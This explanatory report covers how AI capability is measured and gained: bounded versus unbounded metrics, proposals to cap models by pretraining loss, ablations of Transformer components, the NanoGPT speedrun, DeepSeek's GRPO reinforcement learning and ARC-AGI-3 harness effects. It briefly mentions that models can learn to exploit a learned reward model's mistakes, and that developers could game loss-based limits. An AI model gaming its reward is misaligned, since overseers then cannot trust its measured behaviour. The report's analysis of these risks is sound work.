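Here $P$ is performance as a function of compute, $C_0$ is the compute both start with, and $a$ and $b$ are the yearly growth factors. Any other metric is "mighty". They prove that every metric with an upper limit is meek, provided that performance never falls as compute grows. Both developers approach the limit, and there is no room left for a gap. A metric without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than $\log \log C$, which is extremely slow. (This second result also needs a technical condition on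 the metric's growth.)

The same ability can be measured with both kinds of metric. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so this engineer eventually sees little difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. The other wants to hand over the longest task possible at a tolerable error rate, and for this engineer the expensive model's lead keeps growing. To illustrate this, Fogelson and colleagues extend METR's trend for a leading developer and a slower one that starts level with it at GPT-4. The gap in time horizon keeps widening, while the gap in success on tasks of 4 minutes, 1 hour or 4 hours opens and then closes.

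MMLU scores, for example, are near their ceiling of about 93%. Understanding AI lists scores of 86.4% for GPT-4, 88.7% for GPT-4o and 90.2% for GPT-4.1, so even a far better model could gain only about three more points.

A fixed advantage in method is simpler to analyze than a difference in growth rates. Suppose that one developer always gets 2x as much from its compute as another, and that errors per step keep falling as a power law in compute with an exponent of 0.155. On a bounded benchmark, the gap between the two developers disappears in the long run. In nines of reliability, the gap stays constant. In task length, the more efficient developer is always about 11% ahead. That lead is 7 minutes when the other developer can manage one-hour tasks, and 11 hours when it can manage 100-hour tasks. A plot of task length in hours will therefore show a growing gap even though the difference in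 method hasn't changed.

How quickly poorer developers catch up also depends on how widely methods spread. Fogelson and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress reaches everyone, but acknowledge that secret methods or proprietary data could slow poorer developers considerably. On meek metrics, these developers would still catch up as long as some progress is shared, but it could take a long time.

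### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, the choice of metric became a policy question. Pachocki proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that AI companies would promise not to cross until they understood their models' behaviour well enough. On November 30, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued more broadly, in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

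OpenAI's published losses cover a narrow range. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, and that models gained new skills along the way, from fluent conversation to expert-level cybersecurity and results on open mathematical problems. The mathematical breakthroughs began at about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Going from 0.99 to 0.76 raises the average probability of the correct token from 37% to 47%. It also makes the correct version of a 100-token passage about 10 billion times as probable, because the advantage multiplies with every token. No one could have predicted from either figure that the second model could do research mathematics. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody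 had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 that loss is an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that it misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, as with GPT-4o and o3. According to his figures in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal capability index, against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

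*预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, a Chinese column by 极客慢生活 (2026), lists the losses. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had losses between 0.902 and 0.904, while GPT-4.5 reached 0.876. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140. The index is Anthropic's own, but if loss captures most of what matters, it is hard to explain why o3 scored higher than GPT-4.5 despite its higher loss.

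Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. According to 凤凰网, he warned that a developer could adjust its training to make the loss look worse while the model stayed just as strong, at almost no cost. Losses are hard to compare between companies even when developers report them honestly. Mowshowitz points out that loss depends on how a developer splits text into tokens and on its test data, and OpenAI tested its models on its own source code. One company's lower loss might therefore reflect an easier test. Kaplan would still use loss, alongside the finished model's overall capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

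## How much do changes to pretraining gain, and does the gain grow with scale?

Gundlach and colleagues trained language models with and without several changes that developers adopted between 2012 and 2023. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that better algorithms made pretraining about 22,000 times as efficient over that period. Nearly all of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues can account for comes from two changes whose value grew as training runs got bigger, and they had to extrapolate a long way to estimate that growth.

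### Changing one component at a time

The first experiments used a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues replaced one component at a time with an older alternative (an ablation) and tried several learning rates for each version. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

| Newer choice | Older choice | Compute-equivalent gain |
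|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each block of the network | Normalization after it | 1.87x |
| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67x |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17x |
| RMSNorm | Layer normalization | 1.09x |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05x |

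Normalization rescales the numbers inside the network to keep them in a workable range, and RMSNorm is a simpler version of it. Unlike SGD, AdamW adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. The position encoding gives a Transformer the order of the tokens, and the activation function is a simple curve that the network applies to its intermediate results.

None of these changes reaches 2x. Even the largest would raise a benchmark score of 50% to only about 55%, given the slope in Mertens and colleagues' regression. Several also require little code. Moving the normalization step, for example, takes a few lines.

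### Why separate gains don't multiply

The combined gain from several changes can be much smaller than the product of their separate gains in the table. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer by reverting the activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule of a modern one all at once. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern Transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but in their test it was 1.33 times as efficient.

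They found the same kind of shortfall when they compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM. Multiplying the gains from the separate steps gives 21.7x, but the measured gain was 7.9x. Dividing each number by the corresponding figure for the four later changes leaves about 6x for the step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer (21.7/3.55 and 7.9/1.33), so almost all of the shortfall comes from those four changes.

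Gundlach and colleagues suggest an analogy with cars. A Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the rest of the car doesn't fit it. Testing every old part this way would exaggerate how much each new part had contributed. Suppose two changes give a 1.5x gain together but none separately, because each needs the other. Removing either one loses the full 1.5x, so multiplying the two results counts the same gain twice and gives 2.25x instead of 1.5x.

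The size of the shortfall depends on how it is measured. The 1.33x and 7.9x figures come from curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted across many model sizes. Individual training runs instead gave 2.7x for the four components and 5.9x for the whole step from the LSTM. Both methods put the combined gain below the product, but 2.7x isn't far short of 3.55x.

A list of separately measured advantages therefore overstates the lead of a developer that has all of them. A rival with an older design whose parts work well together may be closer behind than the list suggests. Copying one component into an older design may also bring a smaller gain than its ablation figure, because the component was measured in a design that suited it.

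### How a gain can grow with compute

If the newer choices in the table gain the same factor at every scale, they can't explain much of a 22,000-fold improvement. A method whose gain grows with compute could. The reason is easiest to see from the scaling laws for the two methods. Let $C$ be training compute, and suppose that the loss above the floor is $aC^{-\alpha}$ with the old method and $bC^{-\beta}$ with the new one. A run of the old method with compute $C$ is matched by a run of the new method with some smaller compute $C'$, where

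$$bC'^{-\beta} = aC^{-\alpha}$$

Solving for $C'$ and dividing $C$ by it gives the compute-equivalent gain:

$$\frac{C}{C'} = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

If the exponents are equal, $C$ drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows with scale. With $\alpha = 0.08$ and $\beta = 0.10$, the gain is proportional to $C^{0.2}$, so between 1e16 and 1e22 FLOP it grows by a factor of $10^{6 \times 0.2}$, or about 16. A 5x gain would become an 80x gain over that range, even though a difference of 0.02 between the exponents looks trivial on a graph of small training runs.

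The formula also implies that the gain is below 1 when $C$ is small enough. A researcher who tested the new method at that scale would find it worse than the old one and might drop it.

In the formula, $C$ is the old method's compute. If $C$ is instead the compute of a run using the new method, and the gain is measured by how much compute the old method would need to match that run, the exponent becomes $\beta/\alpha - 1$. In the same example, the gain then grows 32-fold instead of 16-fold. "The gain at 1e22 FLOP" can refer to either method's compute.

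### From LSTMs to Transformers

Gundlach and colleagues trained families of models of increasing size to look for differences in exponent. Their Transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and their LSTMs had 1.6 million to 20.5 million. For each family, they fitted a curve to the best loss at each level of compute, using the same loss floor of 1.9.

The exponent was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close enough to the modern one that Gundlach and colleagues treat the later components as equally useful at every scale. If the difference is real, the value of those components would nearly double over a millionfold increase in compute, but that is still tiny compared with the effect of replacing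 the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues also found little difference in exponent between AdamW and SGD.

Gundlach and colleagues put a typical leading training run in 2023 at 1.3e22 FLOP. The fitted curves imply that an LSTM would need roughly 1,400 times as much compute to match an early-style Transformer trained with that amount. If the LSTM is instead the model trained with 1.3e22 FLOP, the implied gain from switching to the Transformer is only about 230x. The larger figure is close to the one that underlies their total.

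*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) attributes the Transformer's advantage at scale mainly to its ability to process all the tokens of a text in parallel. Parallel processing makes large training runs practical on modern chips, but it doesn't by itself explain why a Transformer would need fewer arithmetic operations.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling

Correcting the split between model size and data also helps more in bigger runs, though for a different reason. The 2020 recipe, known as Kaplan scaling after its lead author, and the 2022 Chinchilla recipe recommend similar splits for small training runs, but the difference grows with compute. With ten times the compute, the Kaplan recipe calls for a model about 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as much text, while Chinchilla calls for roughly three times as much of both.

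Under the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use, a developer with 1.3e22 FLOP would train a model of about 50 billion parameters on 43 billion tokens with the Kaplan recipe, or a model of about 6 billion parameters on 370 billion tokens with the Chinchilla recipe. The Kaplan model is far too large for its training data. The gain from balancing model size and data correctly is almost nothing at 1e19 FLOP, about 1.9x at 1e21, 3.7x at 1.3e22 and 18x at 1e24.

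Gundlach and colleagues derived these gains algebraically, by assuming the Chinchilla scaling law is correct and calculating what a developer would lose by following the other recipe.

### Two changes make up most of the total

Gundlach and colleagues multiply all the gains together, after scaling down the component gains to allow for their overlap, and get a total of 3,360x for 2023 relative to an LSTM. An earlier version of the paper gave 6,930x, so revising the experiments and fits roughly halved the estimate.

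| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan scaling | 352x | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7x | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | about 2.6x | 12% |

The last row combines the gains from the ablated components with a 2x gain for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks but use only a few for each token. Gundlach and colleagues took the 2x figure from other people's work.

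The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total gain, measured on a log scale. One advance is enormous, one is moderate and the rest are small, which is the kind of heavy-tailed distribution that favours Yudkowsky's side of the old debate. But at 2017 levels of compute, the Transformer's estimated gain was only 77x, and most of the later increase came from developers buying more chips.

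The fitted exponents imply that a developer with 100 times the compute of another gained about 4.5 times as much from switching from LSTMs to Transformers. A scale-dependent method can therefore widen the gap between rich and poor developers even if both know about it.

Scale also affects who can find such a method. Gundlach and colleagues note that an important innovation may look modest, or even harmful, in small experiments, so it would be hard to spot without a lot of compute. Forethought adds that these methods become easier to find as compute grows. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would then be perhaps 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, a gain too large for a well-equipped laboratory to miss. By this reasoning, keeping such a method secret would stop competitors with little compute from using it, but would only briefly delay those with a lot.

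### The rate of progress depends on the baseline

Scale dependence makes it hard to say how fast algorithms are improving, because the measured rate depends on the baseline. Suppose a developer trains a new mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, increasing the compute but never changing the method. The gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage increases with compute, but the gain over a Transformer without experts stays at 2x, so the rate of progress by that measure is zero.

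Both measurements are correct, but anyone who saw only the first would think the developer was discovering something new each year, when the whole increase came from spending more. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, according to estimates that Gundlach and colleagues cite, so a graph of efficiency against time could show steady "algorithmic progress" long after the last important discovery.

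Measuring the gain from better methods alone requires holding compute constant. Forethought uses the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' results for this. In that version, algorithms became 21,400 times as efficient by 2025 with compute growing as it actually did, but would have become only 155 times as efficient if training runs had stayed at 1e18 FLOP. The doubling time for efficiency rises from about 7 months to about 13. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the Transformer, so progress since that switch would look much slower still.

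In the latest version, the estimated gain over the decade at 1e16 FLOP is only about 20x. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with the 32x hardware gain that Moore's law would give over ten years. For anyone limited to very small training runs, better chips may have mattered more than better methods.

### Weak points in the extrapolation

The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, which is around 2e17 FLOP by the usual formula. The headline figures are for 1.3e22 FLOP, roughly 60,000 times as much, and nobody has trained an LSTM at that scale to check whether the curve stays straight.

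The result is very sensitive to the gap between the two exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap 25% larger or smaller while keeping the predicted loss at 1e16 FLOP at its measured value, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. Without that point fixed, it ranged from 17x to 2,160,000x, but many of those curves no longer match the measured losses, so the first test is fairer.

The statistical error on the exponents is at most 0.001. The larger risk is that somebody could train the LSTMs better, because researchers have published very little on how to scale them. Switching off dropout, a standard technique against overfitting, lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9, a reduction that would take about eight times the compute on the fitted curve. Other untried settings might improve the exponent itself.

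Earlier evidence that exponents differ is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite several studies in which changing the architecture or optimizer barely affected the exponent. They also cite Droppo and Elibol's 2021 study of speech models, in which Transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs.

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, where losses are hard to compare. In a large study they cite, most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in compute efficiency, though the creators of one newer dataset claimed a 10x gain. If better data accounts for most of the progress, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests it might, the ablations left out the main source of progress. Gundlach and colleagues also left tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, out of their total. They cite an estimate that a poor tokenizer can raise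 training costs by 68%.

These omissions could account for the remaining 6.5x gap between 3,360x and 22,000x. Even if the whole gap came from data and other things that Gundlach and colleagues didn't measure, the two scale-dependent changes would still make up 72% of the logarithm of the total. With the low estimate of 485x, they would make up about half. So the finding that a few changes supply much of the gain is more robust than any particular estimate of its size.

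Some methods that Gundlach and colleagues treat as constant may also depend on scale. Forethought cites two papers on mixture-of-experts models in which the gain was much larger than 2x and grew with compute. It was 7x at 1e22 FLOP in one paper and 20x at 1e20 FLOP in the other. These results are badly inconsistent, but either would increase the share of progress that depends on scale. The gain from filtering training data may instead shrink with scale. In another paper Forethought cites, filtering helped small runs but helped less as compute increased, until it was best not to filter at all.

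### Some methods help at every scale

Sanderson and colleagues had proposed a similar division before Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments. They class layer normalization and rotary position encoding as "compute-independent", meaning that they give similar gains in small and large training runs. They class the Transformer and mixture-of-experts models as "compute-dependent", meaning that they help little or do harm in small runs but help a lot in large ones.

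Sanderson and colleagues estimated the Transformer's gain from the translation results in the original 2017 paper. The best earlier English-to-French model took 7.7e19 FLOP to train and the basic Transformer took 3.3e18, a gain of about 23x. A larger Transformer matched a system that had taken about 50 times as much compute, but that system was an ensemble, which uses much more compute to get a slightly better score. Their final estimate was 20x to 50x, a little below the 77x that Gundlach and colleagues got by extrapolating from text prediction. The rough agreement is reassuring because the two methods are so different.

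The paper's own experiments used models of two sizes, trained with nanoGPT, a simple open program for training models like GPT-2. The compute-independent methods together gave a gain of up to 3.5x. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller model worse and about matched the baseline on the larger one. That trend fits the theory, but the experiments never reached a scale at which these methods beat the baseline. The evidence that they eventually do so comes from published results on much larger models.

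Multi-query attention shows why scale can matter. It shrinks the memory a Transformer needs to keep track of earlier tokens. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, which describes the same research, explains that the method brought little benefit at first because memory was not much of a problem for small models, but it became important as models grew. Layer normalization, by contrast, sped up the much smaller networks of 2016 and is still common.

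The two papers lead to different advice about limits on chips. Sanderson and colleagues stress that some methods help even when compute is scarce, so a country without advanced chips can keep improving its models. Gundlach and colleagues stress that most of the past gain depended on ever larger training runs. They differ mainly in emphasis, because a 3.5x gain is useful to a developer with few chips but far too small to replace a thousandfold increase in compute.

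### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small model to a loss of 3.28 on a collection of web text as quickly as possible, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contributors started in May 2024 from a GPT-2 design with 124 million parameters that took 45 minutes to train. Because the hardware, the text and the target loss are fixed, a faster time should mean a better method.

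By March 2026, 36 contributors had set the first 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31x speed-up. METR (2026) classified the ideas behind these records by depth, with the help of an AI model, and attributed about 21x to shallow or moderately difficult changes, such as adjusting a setting or adopting a new software library. One contributor gained 30% mainly by switching to a new library for computing attention. Ideas taken directly from existing papers and libraries accounted for 6.7x, adaptations of existing ideas for 3.0x, and ideas invented for the contest for only 1.6x.

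Much of the speedrun's early improvement came from catching up with what the field already knew. The speedrun is therefore a poor guide to how fast new methods appear, but it does show how far a competent, slightly dated training program can be behind the best one.

Most of the records since January 2025 were very small improvements. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists 76 improvements, with a median time reduction of 1.1%. All but two cut the time by less than 9%. The changes include skipping a layer, changing the numerical precision of one calculation and raising the minimum learning rate. Each contributor built on the previous record, so the times already reflect interactions between the changes, and the individual speedups multiply to exactly the total speedup. The 74 smaller improvements took the record from 214 seconds to about 68, a gain of roughly 3.2x.

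Two large steps followed. The first combined several changes, including a new optimizer, faster arithmetic and a large table of common token sequences, and cut the time by 41% to 39.9 seconds. In October 2026 Brunborg cut it by another 83% to 6.7 seconds, a gain of nearly 6x. On a logarithmic scale, this last step accounts for about half of the improvement since January 2025, and the 74 small steps account for about a third.

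Brunborg's method uses the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a lookup table of which tokens tend to follow each short sequence in a body of 37 billion tokens. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On some passages from well-known books and web pages, its loss fell from between 3.4 and 4.6 to below 0.2, though most of the overall gain came from more ordinary phrases.

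The table probably contains a lot of text that the model never sees in training, so the amount of data was not really fixed in this last step. Part of the 6x comes from the extra data, and the method gained so much because it uses that data with very little compute. The method might also help a large model much less, since a large model trains on far more text and has more room to memorize it.

For a long time, the speedrun seemed to fit Hanson's account of innovation, with dozens of people making tiny improvements and nobody getting far ahead. The October record fits Yudkowsky's account better. It also counts against the idea that a crowd finds the big, easy gains first, because it came after more than two years of competition. But the speedrun is a hobby compared with the research programmes of the large AI companies, and Christiano's argument is about problems on which people spend a lot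 of money.

Small improvements can also take a lot of compute to find. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a two-week experiment on a separate track of the contest, where entrants may change only the optimizer and a few related settings. Two AI agents did about 10,000 training runs, using around 14,000 hours of chip time. They lowered the number of training steps needed by 2%, from 2,990 to 2,930.

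The contest measures time rather than operations (FLOP). *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* used AI models to estimate the operations behind the records and found that savings in FLOP closely matched savings in time. If so, most of the gain came from better learning rather than better use of the chips. However, the FLOP figures are estimates, and many individual records only made the same arithmetic run faster.

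METR cautions that the list of records omits failed ideas, and that what works at 124 million parameters may not work at 100 billion. One idea that did transfer is Muon, an optimizer that contributors developed early in the contest. The Chinese developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it. METR also cites two estimates that the compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen by about 1.6x or 1.7x a year since 2019. That is slower than the average of 2.1x a year in Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation for leading models, as one would expect if large runs benefit more from new methods. However, the periods differ, and one of the two estimates is Gundlach's own.

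### Measuring against last year's methods

If gains grow with compute, past efficiency trends may be a poor guide to what research can achieve on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson guesses that this problem is small, but this assumes that companies measure new methods soon after finding them.

Measurements of an algorithm's gain are most misleading when they are made long after its discovery. In one of Davidson's hypothetical examples, researchers discover mixture-of-experts models when training runs use 1e22 FLOP, but measure the gain only after runs have grown 1,000-fold. Much of the gain they find comes from the extra compute. A company that compares each year's model with the previous year's methods has a far more recent baseline. That baseline already includes older methods such as the Transformer, so the Transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs no longer counts as new progress.

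The fitted exponents imply that, for a method as scale-dependent as the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, a 1,000-fold increase in compute between discovery and measurement would inflate the gain roughly 10-fold, and a threefold increase would inflate it about 1.4-fold.

Davidson describes how a company might do the yearly comparison, again with invented numbers. In 2025 it trains a model with 1e25 FLOP, and in 2026 it trains a better one with 3e25. From the scaling curve for its 2025 methods, it works out that those methods would have needed 1e26 FLOP to match the new model. The gain is then

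$$\frac{10^{26}}{3 \times 10^{25}} \approx 3.3$$

Some of this still comes from the larger training run. To remove it, Davidson proposes that the company also train a model with its 2026 methods and only the 2025 amount of compute, 1e25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5e25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is

$$\frac{2.5 \times 10^{25}}{10^{25}} = 2.5$$

The difference between 3.3x and 2.5x is modest for one year, but over five years the first rate would compound to about 410x and the second to about 98x. Whether the real difference is larger or smaller depends on figures that companies have not published.

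He asks them to publish the second calculation. It would take an extra training run at last year's scale, or a few smaller runs to extrapolate from. A new method that helps only above 1e25 FLOP would add nothing to the result, which is correct for a developer whose compute has stopped growing.

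## How much do changes made after pretraining gain?

Two systems built on the same pretrained model can get very different scores. Because they share their pretraining, the gap must come from changes made afterwards. Post-training changes the model's parameters, while a harness changes only the information and tools available to it.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

Reasoning models learn largely from problems whose answers a computer can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the process in detail. The Chinese company DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with no training beyond pretraining, and turned it into a reasoning model called R1-Zero without showing it any human examples of reasoning. Each training step works like this:

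1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A template tells it to reason first and then give a final answer.
2. A program marks each answer by comparing it with the known solution or, for code, by running it on test cases. Following the template also earns a reward. The program doesn't judge the reasoning.
3. The program compares each answer's reward with those of the other answers to the same question.
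4. It adjusts the parameters to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The comparison in the third step uses the formula

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $A_i$ sets how strongly the update favours or discourages that answer. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn one point each, while the others earn nothing. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, it gets +3.87, so a rare success counts for a lot.

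DeepSeek also limited how much each update could change the model, and penalised the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to score answers to the reasoning problems, because a model can learn to exploit that network's mistakes.

DeepSeek published this method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which simplifies an older one. It is small in the sense that it fits on a page.

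### DeepSeek-V3 before and after

On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for high-school students, R1-Zero's average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. With a majority vote over several attempts, it reached 86.7%.

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took little compute compared with pretraining. Its 10,400 training steps used about 5.3 million answers, which would total about 210 billion tokens if every answer had run to the maximum length. DeepSeek had pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Each token takes more arithmetic in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, because the model must write it before learning from it. Even so, by the usual per-token formula, the reinforcement learning added less than 3% to the pretraining compute. Its share of chip time was probably higher, since writing text one token at a time uses chips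 inefficiently.

Part of the improvement came from longer responses. R1-Zero gradually learned to write more before answering, checking its work and trying other approaches. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length after 8,200 training steps, both response length and accuracy jumped.

The gain also looks larger than it would against an ordinary chatbot, because the starting score of 15.6% comes from a base model, which has learned to continue text. Even conventional fine-tuning would probably have raised that score. The chatbot version of V3 isn't a clean baseline either, because DeepSeek trained it partly on the outputs of an earlier R1 model.

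R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To build R1, the version meant for users, DeepSeek first collected thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then alternated fine-tuning with more reinforcement learning. A reward for sticking to one language made the answers more readable but slightly lowered performance.

### A gain of about 10x

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Anson Ho and Arden Berg (2025), converts improvements like this into pretraining compute. Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve relating the scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their pretraining compute, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match its reasoning counterpart, o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much. Across several tests and pairs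 of models, their central estimate was 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100 times. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts.

Ho and Berg had to guess which models shared a base model. They assumed that o1 and o3 were built on GPT-4o, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. The pretraining losses Kaplan published in 2026 are almost equal within each of these two groups, which supports both guesses.

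The 10x figure also depends on a curve fitted to a few models. Ho and Berg couldn't fit a curve for DeepSeek because it had released too few suitable models. If the general benchmark slope from Mertens and colleagues applied to the AIME, R1-Zero's improvement would be worth about 5,000x. That slope probably doesn't apply, since it comes from other tests, but the difference between 10x and 5,000x shows that a gain on one benchmark is a poor guide to gains on another.

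Reasoning training also helps much more on some tasks than on others. For one version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the estimated gain was four times as large on a mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement, and tests of creative writing and of guessing where a photograph was taken showed little. They suspect that reasoning training works best where a program can check the answers. Benchmarks tend to consist of such tasks, so an average over benchmarks probably overstates the gain on ordinary work.

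Large gains from post-training are not new. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques such as better prompting and tool use, and estimated that most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute on the relevant benchmark. Ho and Berg thought reasoning was worth about as much as many of those earlier techniques but helped with a wider range of tasks. They also thought it was plausibly a bigger advance than the Transformer, at least on the benchmarks they used. That looks doubtful given the later estimate of 77x for the Transformer at 2017 levels of compute, though the two figures measure different things.

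*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objects to all such conversions. It calls reinforcement learning important but "not really quantifiable" as an efficiency gain. Ho and Berg concede part of this in a note, where they say there may not be enough text in the world for the larger pretraining run in their comparison. The conversion still makes sense when a small model with reasoning training matches a larger one without it, but not for abilities that no feasible amount of pretraining would produce.

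Nobody outside the companies can say how fast post-training is improving, because the companies publish too little about the compute it uses. In 2026, one researcher's best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter was that all training methods and data together gain 10x per year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* provides indirect evidence. It found that the best models improved by about 8 points a year on Epoch's capability index before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, although OpenAI didn't release the first one, o1, until September 2024.

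### The cost moves from training to use

Reasoning models need little extra training compute, but they use much more compute per answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated 2 to 3 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with extended thinking turned off. Turning it on multiplied the output by another 10 to 20, for a total of 20 to 60 times as many tokens per answer.

Ho and Berg compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and attributed roughly half of the gain to the training and half to the longer answers. Since gains multiply, a 10x gain would split into about 3x from each. Even the 3x from training requires more computation per answer, because with extended thinking off, the model still gave longer answers than its predecessor.

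A developer could in principle get the same 10x gain by pretraining with ten times the compute. Under the Chinchilla recipe, the model would then have about three times as many parameters, and each token would cost about three times as much to generate. Reasoning saves most of the training cost but uses 20 to 60 times as many tokens per answer. It is therefore worth the money for a hard mathematics problem but not for millions of simple requests.

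This extra cost shrinks quickly, however. Thompson (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, because of competition and better hardware as well as better algorithms. At that pace, even a 60-fold increase in cost would disappear within about two and a half years.

### The same model in two harnesses

Researchers can compare harnesses on the same model, because changing the harness doesn't change the model's parameters. Many of the best examples from 2026 use ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players.

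ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses the benchmark's organisers use. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model selects what to keep in its notes. The provider adapter uses the features each company built for its own models. For OpenAI's models, it preserves their hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long.

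In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapter, as Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The harness also changed how the leading companies' models ranked:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

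The three models are 31 points apart with the standard harness and less than 3 apart with the adapters, partly because of a ceiling effect. Anthropic's model leads OpenAI's by 11 points with the standard harness but trails it by 2 with the adapters. (The adapter score for Anthropic's model comes from ARC Prize's results table.)

The better harness didn't need more compute. At the highest reasoning setting, the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000 with the standard harness and 98.6% for about $17,000 with the adapter. With reasoning turned off, the adapter still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%, so the preserved reasoning can hardly explain the whole gain.

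OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the standard harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on two existing settings, one that retained the reasoning and one that summarised old material, the score rose to 38.3% and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

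Only two settings changed, and much of the threefold gain came from removing a handicap imposed by the standard harness. OpenAI trains and deploys its models with their reasoning retained, but the harness discarded reasoning that the models had learned to rely on. People who used GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own products already had both settings. ARC Prize responded that it uses a standard setup to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

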